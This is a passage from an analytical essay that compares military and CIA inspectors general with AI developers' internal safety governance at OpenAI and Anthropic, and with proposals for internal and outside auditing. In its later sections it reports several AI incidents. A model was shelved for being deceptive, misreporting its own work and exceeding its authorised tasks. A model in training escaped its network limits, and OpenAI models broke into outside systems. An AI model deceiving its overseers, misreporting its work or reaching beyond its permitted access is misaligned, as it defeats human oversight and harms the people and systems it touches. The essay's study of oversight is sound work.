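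The Army's IG later investigated individual commanders. The Department of the Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski* records that it substantiated an allegation of dereliction of duty against Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, who had led the military police brigade. In 2005 the IG cleared Sanchez. The two officers had different responsibilities, so the different outcomes do not prove favouritism, but the decision to clear Sanchez is hard to reconcile with Jones's criticism of him.

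### When the client may be at fault

The Army's IG did well on My Lai and badly on Abu Ghraib, and the Naval IG did badly on Tailhook. In all three inquiries, the IG worked for the leaders of its own service. The inquiries differed in whether the person directing each one wanted a full answer, and whether that person's own conduct, or a superior's, was at issue.

Westmoreland seems to have wanted to know what had happened. His office told Ridenhour within two weeks that an investigation was under way, and he referred the case for criminal investigation soon after Wilson reported. Wilson's evidence implicated a company and perhaps the colonel above it. Westmoreland had commanded American forces in Vietnam at the time of the massacre, but the inquiry did not cover his command, and it is impossible to know how he would have reacted if it had.

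Howard worked for a Secretary who had been at the convention. He narrowed the Naval IG's inquiry and, in Davis's account, turned down a larger one. In the Abu Ghraib case, the acting Army Secretary asked his IG to assess procedures that the Army's leadership was responsible for, so a finding of systemic failure would have reflected badly on the man who had ordered the inspection.

It would be circular to conclude that a leader wanted the truth because the inquiry found it, but some signs of a leader's intent were visible before anyone knew the result. By the end of November 1991, Howard had replaced a broad written order with a narrow oral one and, according to Davis, had refused him the staff he wanted. An outsider who knew this could have predicted a weak report.

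Congress may also have influenced Westmoreland. Ridenhour had sent his letter to 23 of its members, and the IG told Wilson that several of them were very upset, so Westmoreland could not have dropped the matter quietly. The adviser succeeded partly because people outside the Army already knew of the allegation. Schlanger found that civil liberties offices depend on the same kind of outside support.

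An inquiry requested by an official whose own conduct is in question is not always weak. Garrett asked the DoD IG for an investigation that then questioned his honesty, and Rumsfeld appointed a panel that criticised his department. Neither the DoD IG's staff nor the panel depended on the man who requested the work for promotion, and Schlesinger and his colleagues were at the end of their public careers. Peers lacked that independence and still blamed generals, but they were junior to him.

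The three inquiries suggest that an investigator close to the leadership can find serious wrongdoing by subordinates but needs more independence to expose wrongdoing by the leaders themselves. A safety team that works for an AI company's chief executive might be good at discovering that engineers skipped a test, but it would be less able to report that they skipped it because the chief executive had insisted on a release date.

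### What famous cases leave out

We cannot tell from three scandals how often military inspectors fail. People remember these scandals because something terrible happened and, in most cases, someone mishandled the inquiry. When an inspector general warns a commander about a problem and the commander fixes it, there may be no public record.

Quiet failures, such as a case that an IG never asks to open, are just as hard to see. The auditor's record has the same problem, since the DoD IG's Tailhook reports are famous because they found so much, while few people remember an audit that missed something. Nobody knows which kind of hidden case is more common, so there is no simple way to correct for the bias.

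Comparing separate investigations of the same case is more informative. At Tailhook, two sets of investigators examined the same three nights at the same hotel and reported very different numbers, so at least one inquiry run by the service's own leaders missed most of what there was to find. Outsiders would have to reinvestigate a random sample of ordinary IG cases to learn how often that happens. GAO's review of military IGs came closest to this, but it did not test whether the IGs' conclusions were right.

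## The CIA before and after its inspector general became independent

Until 1990 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) chose its inspector general (IG) and could dismiss him. Since then the President has appointed the IG with the Senate's consent. This allows a comparison of the two arrangements within one organisation, although much besides the IG's status changed over those years.

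### An inspector who worked for the director

Lyman Kirkpatrick had hoped to lead the CIA until polio put him in a wheelchair. He became its second IG in 1953 and kept the job for eight years. Radsan (2010), in *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, a history with Ryan Check as co-author, describes how Kirkpatrick saw the role. An IG should suggest improvements, and if managers rejected one, the responsibility was theirs from then on. (Radsan is a former CIA lawyer.)

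Kirkpatrick was blunt within those limits. He attacked the clandestine service, which recruits spies and runs secret operations, for general incompetence and for testing LSD on people without their knowledge. Managers did little in response, and the public learned of the drug experiments only through Senate hearings in the 1970s. He also wrote a report on the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and gave it to the incoming director instead of the outgoing one. The new director was displeased and recalled every copy.

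The CIA's inspector general could raise abuses even before the office became independent. War on the Rocks' *An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger* gives the example of Operation Chaos, a search for foreign agitators in the movement against the Vietnam War. The CIA opened files on thousands of Americans, including 14 members of Congress, and an inspector general who served at the director's pleasure raised the matter in 1972.

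But staff had reason to be wary of the office. Floyd Paseman, a career officer, suspected his station chief of taking government furniture and told a visiting IG in confidence. The IG and the chief were close friends, and Paseman's boss immediately turned on him. Paseman wrote that he did not trust another IG investigation until the President began appointing the IG.

The Iran-Contra affair drew attention to weaknesses in the CIA inspector general's office. Congress found that the CIA had helped to finance, train and supply rebels in Nicaragua despite a congressional ban. The investigating committees concluded that the IG's office had lacked the "manpower, resources, and tenacity" to find facts that other investigators found. A special counsel brought in by the director found that the office had too few investigators, that they had no formal training, and that they did not keep transcripts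 or signed statements of their interviews. He also found that in six weeks they had written a 40-page report on the agency's part in the arms sales to Iran, which proved essentially accurate.

More staff and better training could fix those faults, but not another one mentioned in the CIA's own history of the office. Inspectors, including the IG and his deputy, often went back to work in the units they had inspected.

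### A deal with the director

William Webster, who became director after the affair, asked Congress to let him fix the office himself. Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican who had proposed a statutory IG, was sceptical. At a March 1988 hearing, recorded in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *S. 1818-To Establish an Independent Inspector General* (1988), he pointed out that the CIA had claimed to fix the same office in 1976. The agency had promised then, almost exactly as Webster was promising now, that the IG would report directly to the director and rank with his deputies.

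Webster also planned to make a posting to the IG's office a regular step in the careers of the CIA's most promising officers. This would probably have raised the quality of the staff, but it would also have sent more inspectors back to work for people they had inspected.

Specter nevertheless agreed to hold back his bill if Webster sent Congress reports on the IG's work twice a year. Members of Congress found the first report inadequate and said the second left out some of the IG's reports. When a House subcommittee asked to see IG reports, Webster refused. He then let the chairman and some of the staff read them without taking notes, and later allowed notes. In July 1989 he wrote to committee members opposing a proposal to give them the reports, and within days Specter revived his bill.

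In November the Senate voted 64 to 34 to set aside an attempt to remove the IG provisions, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 289*. President George H. W. Bush, a former CIA director, signed the law on 30 November 1989. Webster had been free to show that an IG who worked for him could satisfy Congress, but his handling of the reports was a large part of why he failed to persuade it.

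### What the 1989 law changed

| | Before the law | After the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the IG? | The director | The President, with the Senate's consent |
| Who can remove the IG? | The director | The President, who must give the intelligence committees his reasons |
| Who receives the IG's reports? | The director | The director and the intelligence committees |
| Can the director stop an inquiry? | Yes | Yes, to protect vital national security interests, but he must explain why to the committees |

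The director has seven days to send that explanation, and the IG may add comments. Before the law, a director could already exempt part of the CIA from inspection, although Webster knew of none who had. The law added a duty to explain any decision to stop an inquiry. Bush had worried that foreigners would stop trusting the CIA with their identities, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the director's power to halt an inquiry eased his objections.

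An AI developer could write a similar rule, under which the chief executive may halt a safety inquiry but must tell the board why within a week.

As under the 1978 Act, the agency's director supervises the IG and can comment on the twice-yearly report but not withhold it. The IG goes directly to the committees in certain cases, such as when a current or former senior official is under investigation, when the IG cannot get important documents, or when the IG and the director cannot settle a dispute about the IG's duties.

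The director also kept some other powers. Only he can punish employees who refuse to cooperate, and the IG must follow his policies when hiring. *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (Kaiser, 1989) concluded that the new office had more autonomy than the old one but less than IGs had under the 1978 Act.

### Webster's objections

Webster's warnings were specific enough to check against what happened.

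He thought that employees would say less to an IG whose reports went to Congress, and that subpoena power would hinder inquiries, which depend on willing cooperation. Nobody seems to have measured candour before and after the law, so the evidence is anecdotal. Paseman's story suggests that some officers would trust an independent IG more. Frederick Hitz, the first IG under the new law, had once been an operations officer, and Radsan reports that the clandestine service still respected him after eight years of difficult investigations. But Radsan also describes the IG's staff as unpopular at headquarters, and in the 2000s operations officers complained that the IG was out to get them.

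Hitz's background may have helped. Two statutory IGs told the 1988 hearing that an IG at the CIA would need experience in intelligence, partly to know what to ask, and the law made such experience a criterion for the job. Subpoenas turned out to be of limited use. Robin Ashton, a nominee for the post, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2021) that they do not reach other government agencies and can take a lot of time and resources.

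The evidence on Webster's fear about secrets is mixed. GAO told the hearing that it knew of no case in which a statutory IG had weakened security. June Gibbs Brown, then the Defense Department's IG, said she had had no trouble protecting secrets at the department's intelligence agencies. Webster replied, reasonably, that the CIA had many more foreign sources and that the Defense IG mainly looked for fraud and waste. News of the CIA IG's investigations did get out. Radsan had to rely almost entirely on press accounts, which he says came largely from leaks by CIA officials and congressional staff. But leaking a finding is different from exposing a spy, and the leaks he describes did not come specifically from the IG's office. It is not publicly known whether foreign services held anything back.

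The worry that the director would lose a management tool looks weakest. Webster wanted the IG "directly involved in improving overall agency management". The new law still required the IG to keep the director informed about problems, and gave the IG direct access to him. Britt Snider, who succeeded Hitz in 1998, used his last message before retiring to criticise how the CIA was run. Secrecy News' *CIA Inspector General Speaks Out* (2001) quotes his complaint that it was "often impossible to know where money is". Snider's office also surveyed employees about morale, which it found to be generally high. He could advise on management in these ways while reporting to Congress.

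He could also investigate the director's predecessor, and one of his cases concerned John Deutch, who had misused classified information on his home computer. CIA management had declined to refer the matter for prosecution.

### The 2004 review of interrogations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists at secret prisons abroad and interrogated some with methods that included waterboarding, which makes a person feel he is drowning. John Helgerson, a career analyst who had become IG in 2002, began reviewing the programme in January 2003.

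The first warnings came from inside the clandestine service. Its head told the IG that he had heard allegations of unauthorised methods against a prisoner and asked for an investigation. Other employees had separately told the IG's office that they feared human rights violations. This counts against Webster's argument, because the people he expected to fall silent came forward. They may have had mixed motives. Radsan notes that senior CIA officials sometimes use an IG investigation to fend off other scrutiny, and a manager who reports a problem early also protects himself.

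As IG, Helgerson had wide access and a legal right to it. His staff conducted more than 100 interviews, including one with the director, collected over 38,000 pages of documents and visited interrogation sites. They also watched the CIA's videotapes of interrogations, which the agency later destroyed. An adviser with the director's full support might have seen as much, but would have had no legal right to see it.

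The inspector general let the people concerned respond before he finished his report. The CIA's medical staff, who had a role in the interrogations, sent him a memo on the draft in January 2004.

The CIA Inspector General's final report, *Special Review*, is dated 7 May 2004 and covers September 2001 to October 2003. According to an archive's summary, it examined mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, the use of smoke to make prisoners vomit, painful positions and excessive waterboarding. Some of these acts were apparently unauthorised. One prisoner died after four days of detention and brutal interrogation. The review also considered whether the harsh methods had worked, and found it hard to measure whether they had produced information the CIA could not have got otherwise.

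That question went beyond whether interrogators had followed the rules. Supporters defended the programme mainly by its results, so the review gave readers a reason to doubt the case for the programme itself.

The CIA Inspector General (2004) wrote in a covering letter that the report did not include the investigations into two prisoners' deaths in Iraq. The letter went to Brent Scowcroft, who chaired the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, a small panel that looks into possibly unlawful intelligence activities. Scowcroft had asked for the report and later asked for the documents behind it. Congress had a legal claim to the IG's work, but because the programme was secret, only the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees received the report in 2004. The other members did not see it until 2006.

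The review probably contributed to a 2004 pause in the harsh methods and to closer control, but it did not end the programme, and how much it changed is hard to say. George Tenet, then the director, signed formal guidelines on confinement and interrogation in the month the review began. By the CIA's own account, it last waterboarded anyone in March 2003, more than a year before the report. In June 2004 Tenet suspended the harsh methods while officials reconsidered their legality, but interrogators were using some of them again within months. In 2005 the Justice Department issued new opinions allowing them, and President Obama banned them in January 2009.

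*CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009) became public in censored form in August 2009, after the ACLU requested it under freedom of information law. A fuller version followed in 2016, with details about psychologists who had acted as interrogators.

The White House also reacted. Radsan cites a report by the journalist Jane Mayer that Vice President Dick Cheney summoned Helgerson after the review, and says Cheney made clear he did not want the IG looking too deeply. The 1989 law had made the IG harder for the director to control, but the President could still remove the IG.

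### When the director investigated the inspector

In 2007 Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, asked a senior aide to look into the inspector general's office. Operations officers had complained that its investigations were unfair. Members of Congress objected loudly when they heard of the inquiry. The following year Helgerson, the inspector general, agreed to have an ombudsman in his office to hear complaints, and adopted internal guidelines meant to make investigations fairer and more transparent.

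The officers had reasonable grounds for complaint. Critics had accused them of timidity before September 2001 and of brutality afterwards, sometimes for acts that government lawyers had approved. An IG's report can damage a career, and the IG's independence makes a careless report hard to correct. The changes also look mild, since an ombudsman and published standards would improve most investigative offices, and neither took away the IG's right to open an investigation.

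But the timing and the choice of investigator were bad. The interrogation programme was still running, and Helgerson had criticised it. In 2005, at Congress's request, he had also finished a review of whether CIA officers should answer for failures before the September 11 attacks. It faulted Tenet for having no effective plan against terrorism and recommended a board to examine particular officers' performance. A summary became public in the summer of 2007, and news of Hayden's inquiry followed in October. Hitz told The New York Times that it was "not proper" for a director to examine the IG's work. He was defending his old office, but an IG who knows that the director may investigate him has a reason to avoid annoying the director.

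Hayden could have sent the officers' complaints to someone outside the CIA, much as the Army sends a complaint against an IG to the next higher IG. An outside reviewer could have recommended the same ombudsman without raising the same suspicion.

The law made a difference here. Before 1990, a director who had lost patience with his IG could have replaced him. Hayden had to negotiate, and Helgerson stayed until 2009.

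### The law, the people and Congress

Radsan concludes that the statutory office's results "may charitably be described as 'mixed.'" He finds that the office did not expose major failings that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that the more serious the incident was, the less well the office worked as a check. He allows that the IG sometimes showed an independence that might have been impossible without the law. His evidence is incomplete because most of the IG's work is secret, and problems the office fixed quietly would not appear in the newspapers he relied on.

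Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within?* is more positive. It examines five IG reviews of how the government treated people's rights in the name of national security. Courts often cannot help in such cases because plaintiffs struggle to show that they have a right to sue, and the government can claim that the evidence is a state secret (Sinnar 2012, *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*). An IG with access to the files does not face those obstacles. The reviews varied a lot in quality, but several revealed a great deal about secret conduct and identified violations of law that no court had examined. They were much less successful at getting redress for victims, consequences for senior officials or firm limits on future agency conduct.

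The interrogation review fits that pattern closely. Its findings were detailed and damaging, and other people decided what to do with them.

Some of the improvement at the CIA clearly came from the law, which gave the committees the IG's reports and kept the director from dismissing the IG. But the office also grew and became more professional under Hitz, and Webster had promised extra staff and training even without a new law. Better resources alone might have produced some of the better investigations.

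Personality mattered under both systems. Kirkpatrick, whom the director could fire at will, was harsher than Snider, who had far more protection. Radsan thinks Snider, who had drafted the bill that became the 1989 law, was a good IG but no better than Hitz, a former insider.

Congress's interest is the hardest influence to separate from the law's effect, because that interest helped produce the law. Angry committee members forced the change in 1989, and Congress asked for the review that criticised Tenet. Without that interest, the inspector general's right to report to the committees would have mattered much less.

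Snider and Battaglia (2013), arguing for an independent IG for the National Security Agency, wrote that laws creating such IGs would not guarantee that someone detected and reported every violation but would improve the chances. That seems a fair description of the CIA's experience.

Sherman Funk, then the State Department's IG, warned the 1988 hearing that no law could protect the independence of an IG who was willing to give it up. Nearly forty years later, Platte Moring reportedly froze the boat-strikes proposal, which fits that warning.

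## AI safety teams as advisers to company leadership

An Act of Congress protects the CIA's inspector general, but no comparable law protects the people who lead safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic. They depend mainly on their employers' own safety frameworks. They are mostly advisers, because they work for or alongside the executives who decide what to train and release. Each company also has a body outside management that sees some of their work.

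### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group is still an adviser, and top management can accept or reject the safeguards it recommends. Its members are leaders from across the company. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, so the group's advice can matter long before launch.

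The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, oversees these decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. If a general ignores an inspection's findings, the IG can at most refer the problem to the next higher headquarters, whereas OpenAI's directors could stop a launch, but only if someone told them about the problem.

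California and the European Union now require large developers to publish a framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet that requirement. The advisory group, the head of preparedness and several other executives can propose changes to it. The legal department runs the process and decides which changes the company needs. The board committee sees important changes "for oversight", but the framework does not require its approval. OpenAI must publish important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

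The directors also have one duty that OpenAI cannot easily drop. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they let the company restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. The most important, in the campaign's view, is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This duty is closer to a statutory IG's legal duties than anything in the company's own frameworks, but it applies to the directors and not to the safety staff.

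### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes one designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and monitors whether the work has enough resources. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took the post in October 2024.

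Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The report goes through these steps:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the officer read the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about training and release.
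4. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism.

Anthropic's board and trust normally find out after the decision, but both must approve the report if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. A second approval makes sense here because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

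Anthropic's officer has more power than any inspector general. Army IGs do not approve even draft policies, but the officer approves a release and may then receive a complaint that it broke the policy. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by letting staff report a breach anonymously, letting them take it to an executive who does not report to the officer, and requiring that complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. The last requirement resembles the Army's rule for accusations against a commander, but the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive.

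The trust is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Congress. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company must brief it regularly. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, except through those directors.

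The majority that Anthropic's trust holds on the company's board may be weaker than it looks. The trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three more, according to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an account by the news aggregator Head Topics. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the directors whom the trust does not choose. One founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, will sit on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If these accounts are right, the trust would need some help from the people it oversees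 to take over the board.

Expertise is another limit. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may judge an organisation very well, but they will need Anthropic's own staff to explain test results to them.

Google DeepMind has less oversight by people outside management because it is part of Google. It has no counterpart to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework assigned approval of safety plans to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council.

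| | Army command IG | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads the work? | An officer on the general's staff | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who receives the advice? | The general | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive, who decides together with the officer |
| Who makes the decision? | The general | OpenAI's leadership, though a board committee can delay a release | The chief executive and the officer, and sometimes also the board and the trust |
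| Who else is told? | A higher IG, mainly about accusations against the general | The board committee | The board and the trust, after most decisions |
| Who can remove the adviser? | The general, for cause | Company leadership | The policy does not say, but abolishing the post would need the board's approval |

The main similarity is that the adviser works closely with the leader and has no protected term. Anthropic's policy would not stop the company from replacing its officer with someone more agreeable.

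Safety teams at the two companies differ from command IGs in two large ways. Command IGs generally need the general's permission to investigate, while safety staff do not have to ask each time because both companies' frameworks require tests and risk assessments. The companies also publish some of the results. A third difference is less favourable to the companies, because a safety researcher who owns shares may gain a lot from a successful release, while an Army IG gains nothing when a brigade does well.

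### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

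OpenAI's own researchers flagged GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become better at sticking with hard tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

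Press accounts do not identify the person or committee that made the decision. They attribute it to OpenAI as a company, and Jain explained it in public. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or the board's committee may have insisted on it. Outsiders cannot tell, so the case does not show whether the board's check works.

Outsiders could see that the release did not happen, but they could verify little else. Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not name the evaluations. Without the names and scores, outsiders could not judge how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results.

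This is still good evidence for the adviser model, because the company's own staff found a fault before release and its leaders cancelled a launch planned for the following month. The news came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, a bad time for a company to cancel a product. An outside auditor might have found the same fault but would probably have needed longer.

It was also a fairly easy case for an adviser. Customers do not want a model that misreports its own work, so safety and commercial interests were aligned. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into an Australian health database. The finding concerned a model's behaviour and did not accuse any executive. A better test of independence would be a profitable model that customers liked but that endangered other people, or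 a finding that the leaders had ignored an earlier warning.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap Astra 6.1, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection applies even when the adviser and the leader both do their jobs well, because the public cannot tell whether they have.

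### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Safety staff can also use a written promise to restrain their leaders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. A safety team could cite that commitment in an argument about a deadline.

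Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two main situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but it may stop waiting once it believes it has lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have good safeguards. It must then at least match those safeguards before going ahead.

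These conditions deliberately leave out the most worrying situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, and a pledge that nobody expects a company to keep has little value. But the old pledge mattered most under competition, because that is when leaders are most likely to talk themselves into a risk, and the new conditions no longer cover that case.

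Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic describes its governance rules as similar to those in the previous policy, so version 3.0 was probably adopted the same way. The two people whose decisions the pledge restricted were therefore probably the ones entitled to propose dropping it. The board had to agree. The trust could influence the board through the directors it elects, but its own agreement was not required.

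Publicity was the other check. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons, so critics knew what had changed. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one critic, Nathan Calvin, included the loss of the unilateral commitment in a list of complaints about the company, and that Amodei answered him at length. Amodei listed costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. The criticism did not lead Anthropic to restore the commitment.

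The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* helps explain what leverage the safety staff may have lost. Its author worked on the original idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. One aim was to force companies to develop protections faster. If a company has said that it cannot safely train a stronger model without certain protections, everyone who wants that model has a reason to help build them. Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect from a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it calls the goals in it public goals rather than hard commitments. A safety team can embarrass its leaders over a missed goal, but it has less leverage than if it could tell them that the policy forbids the next step.

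Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, strengthening oversight in some ways and weakening it in others. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the required distribution of the full Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents were very sensitive. The restriction is understandable in a growing company, but it means that fewer employees can tell when the public version leaves out something important.

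### Teams that disappeared

A company's leaders can also ignore an adviser by closing the adviser's team. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and distributed its work among other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

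OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed Superalignment among the teams whose recommendations the company would collect, but it did not oblige the company to keep the team. The Department of Homeland Security relied on a similar gap when it cut its civil rights staff.

OpenAI has since closed other teams. In October 2024 it closed the AGI Readiness group, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The group's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and made the team's leader chief futurist.

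OpenAI's closure of safety teams is not enough to show that it stopped caring about safety, since their members can continue the work elsewhere. Two years after Superalignment closed, internal alignment tests stopped a major release. The groups that closed mostly dealt with broad or long-term questions, while the groups that assess models for release have survived. There are too few cases to be sure why, but the company needs test results before it can launch anything, and the law now requires it to publish risk assessments. Schlanger advised the NSA to make the adviser part of a required routine, and OpenAI's experience gives that advice some support.

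### Access to training, at the leader's discretion

Much of the danger now arises before release, and people inside the company are best placed to notice it. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in its network settings and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a post the company published in November. An inspector who arrived after the launch would have been too late to interrupt the incident and could only have described it.

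OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* also covers changes that involve safety staff more closely in training. ITHome reports that OpenAI is introducing a "safety case" process, which requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. The company admits that this slows releases. It has also built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures require people who know the company's systems in detail and are present when the model runs.

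Safety staff need the company's leaders to give them computing power and to wait for their results. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. In August the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Leike's team struggled to get its share of computing power in 2024, but after the summer's break-ins OpenAI's leaders were willing to devote much more to safety. This suggests that safety advisers' resources depend heavily on how worried the leaders are.

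Anthropic's latest decision shows how much a willing chief executive can do. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve its protection of the models and its alignment standards, and it moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Amodei said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

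A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the company would not slow down on its own. Anthropic then did slow down, at least briefly, without the old pledge and shortly after going public. That counts in favour of leaving such choices to leaders who take the risks seriously. But Amodei chose the length of the pause and the standard for ending it. If he decides in January that the company is ready, a safety team member who disagrees can object to him or ask the board to step in, but cannot extend the pause.

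### The companies' case for keeping safety inside

Both companies defend having their own experts assess the risk and their own leaders decide what to do. Jain said of the Astra decision that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. If so, somebody has to weigh the danger against the benefits, and executives can see both. Anthropic adds that thresholds and tests go out of date quickly, so it wants room for judgement rather than a fixed list of controls. It also wants many parts of the company to work on its safety goals, which a colleague can arrange more easily than an outsider.

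Anthropic says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants for its Risk Reports. A company that waited for a mature auditing profession would have nobody checking its models in the meantime.

The companies can also point to real losses, though their leaders chose when to accept them. OpenAI lost a product launch, and Anthropic lost at least six weeks. In its share filing, Anthropic warned investors that its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's claims of progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary by the trust, which at least gives the trustees a place to disagree in public.

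Anthropic, which does not defend internal oversight as the ideal, says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

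## Arm's-length auditing of AI developers

Anthropic has not handed that decision to third parties. But since the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders examine much more of their work, and researchers have proposed further ways to check what company leaders say about risk.

Those who check an AI developer can be more or less independent of its management. An internal audit function is part of the company but reports to its board. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation and has continuing access inside the company. An outside auditor examines the company under contract and gives an opinion that others can rely on.

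### An internal auditor for the board

Directors who do not work at a company full time learn about its risks mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed using internal auditors to give the boards of AI developers a second source of information. Internal auditors are independent of senior management and are standard at banks and listed companies.

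Companies usually keep these auditors separate from the staff who build the product and from the specialists who help those staff manage risk. A safety team belongs with the specialists. It can tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the auditors can advise on how far to trust that assessment.

At an AI developer, the auditors could check how the company decides which dangers to test for, and could challenge anyone who plays down a worrying result. They could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework. An engineer who feared retaliation could take a concern to them.

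Schuett cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as a cautionary example because the directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information. Schuett admits it is hard to say what an internal auditor would have changed. Better information might have helped the directors make their case, but it would not have given them the power to keep their seats.

Gomez and colleagues worked out in December 2025 what such a function might do in practice. It could examine three things:

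- **The models.** This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards.
- **The systems around the models**, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. These change more slowly, and auditors already know how to check similar systems at other companies.
- **The company's decisions**, such as who approves a release. Reviews of these are cheap and stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

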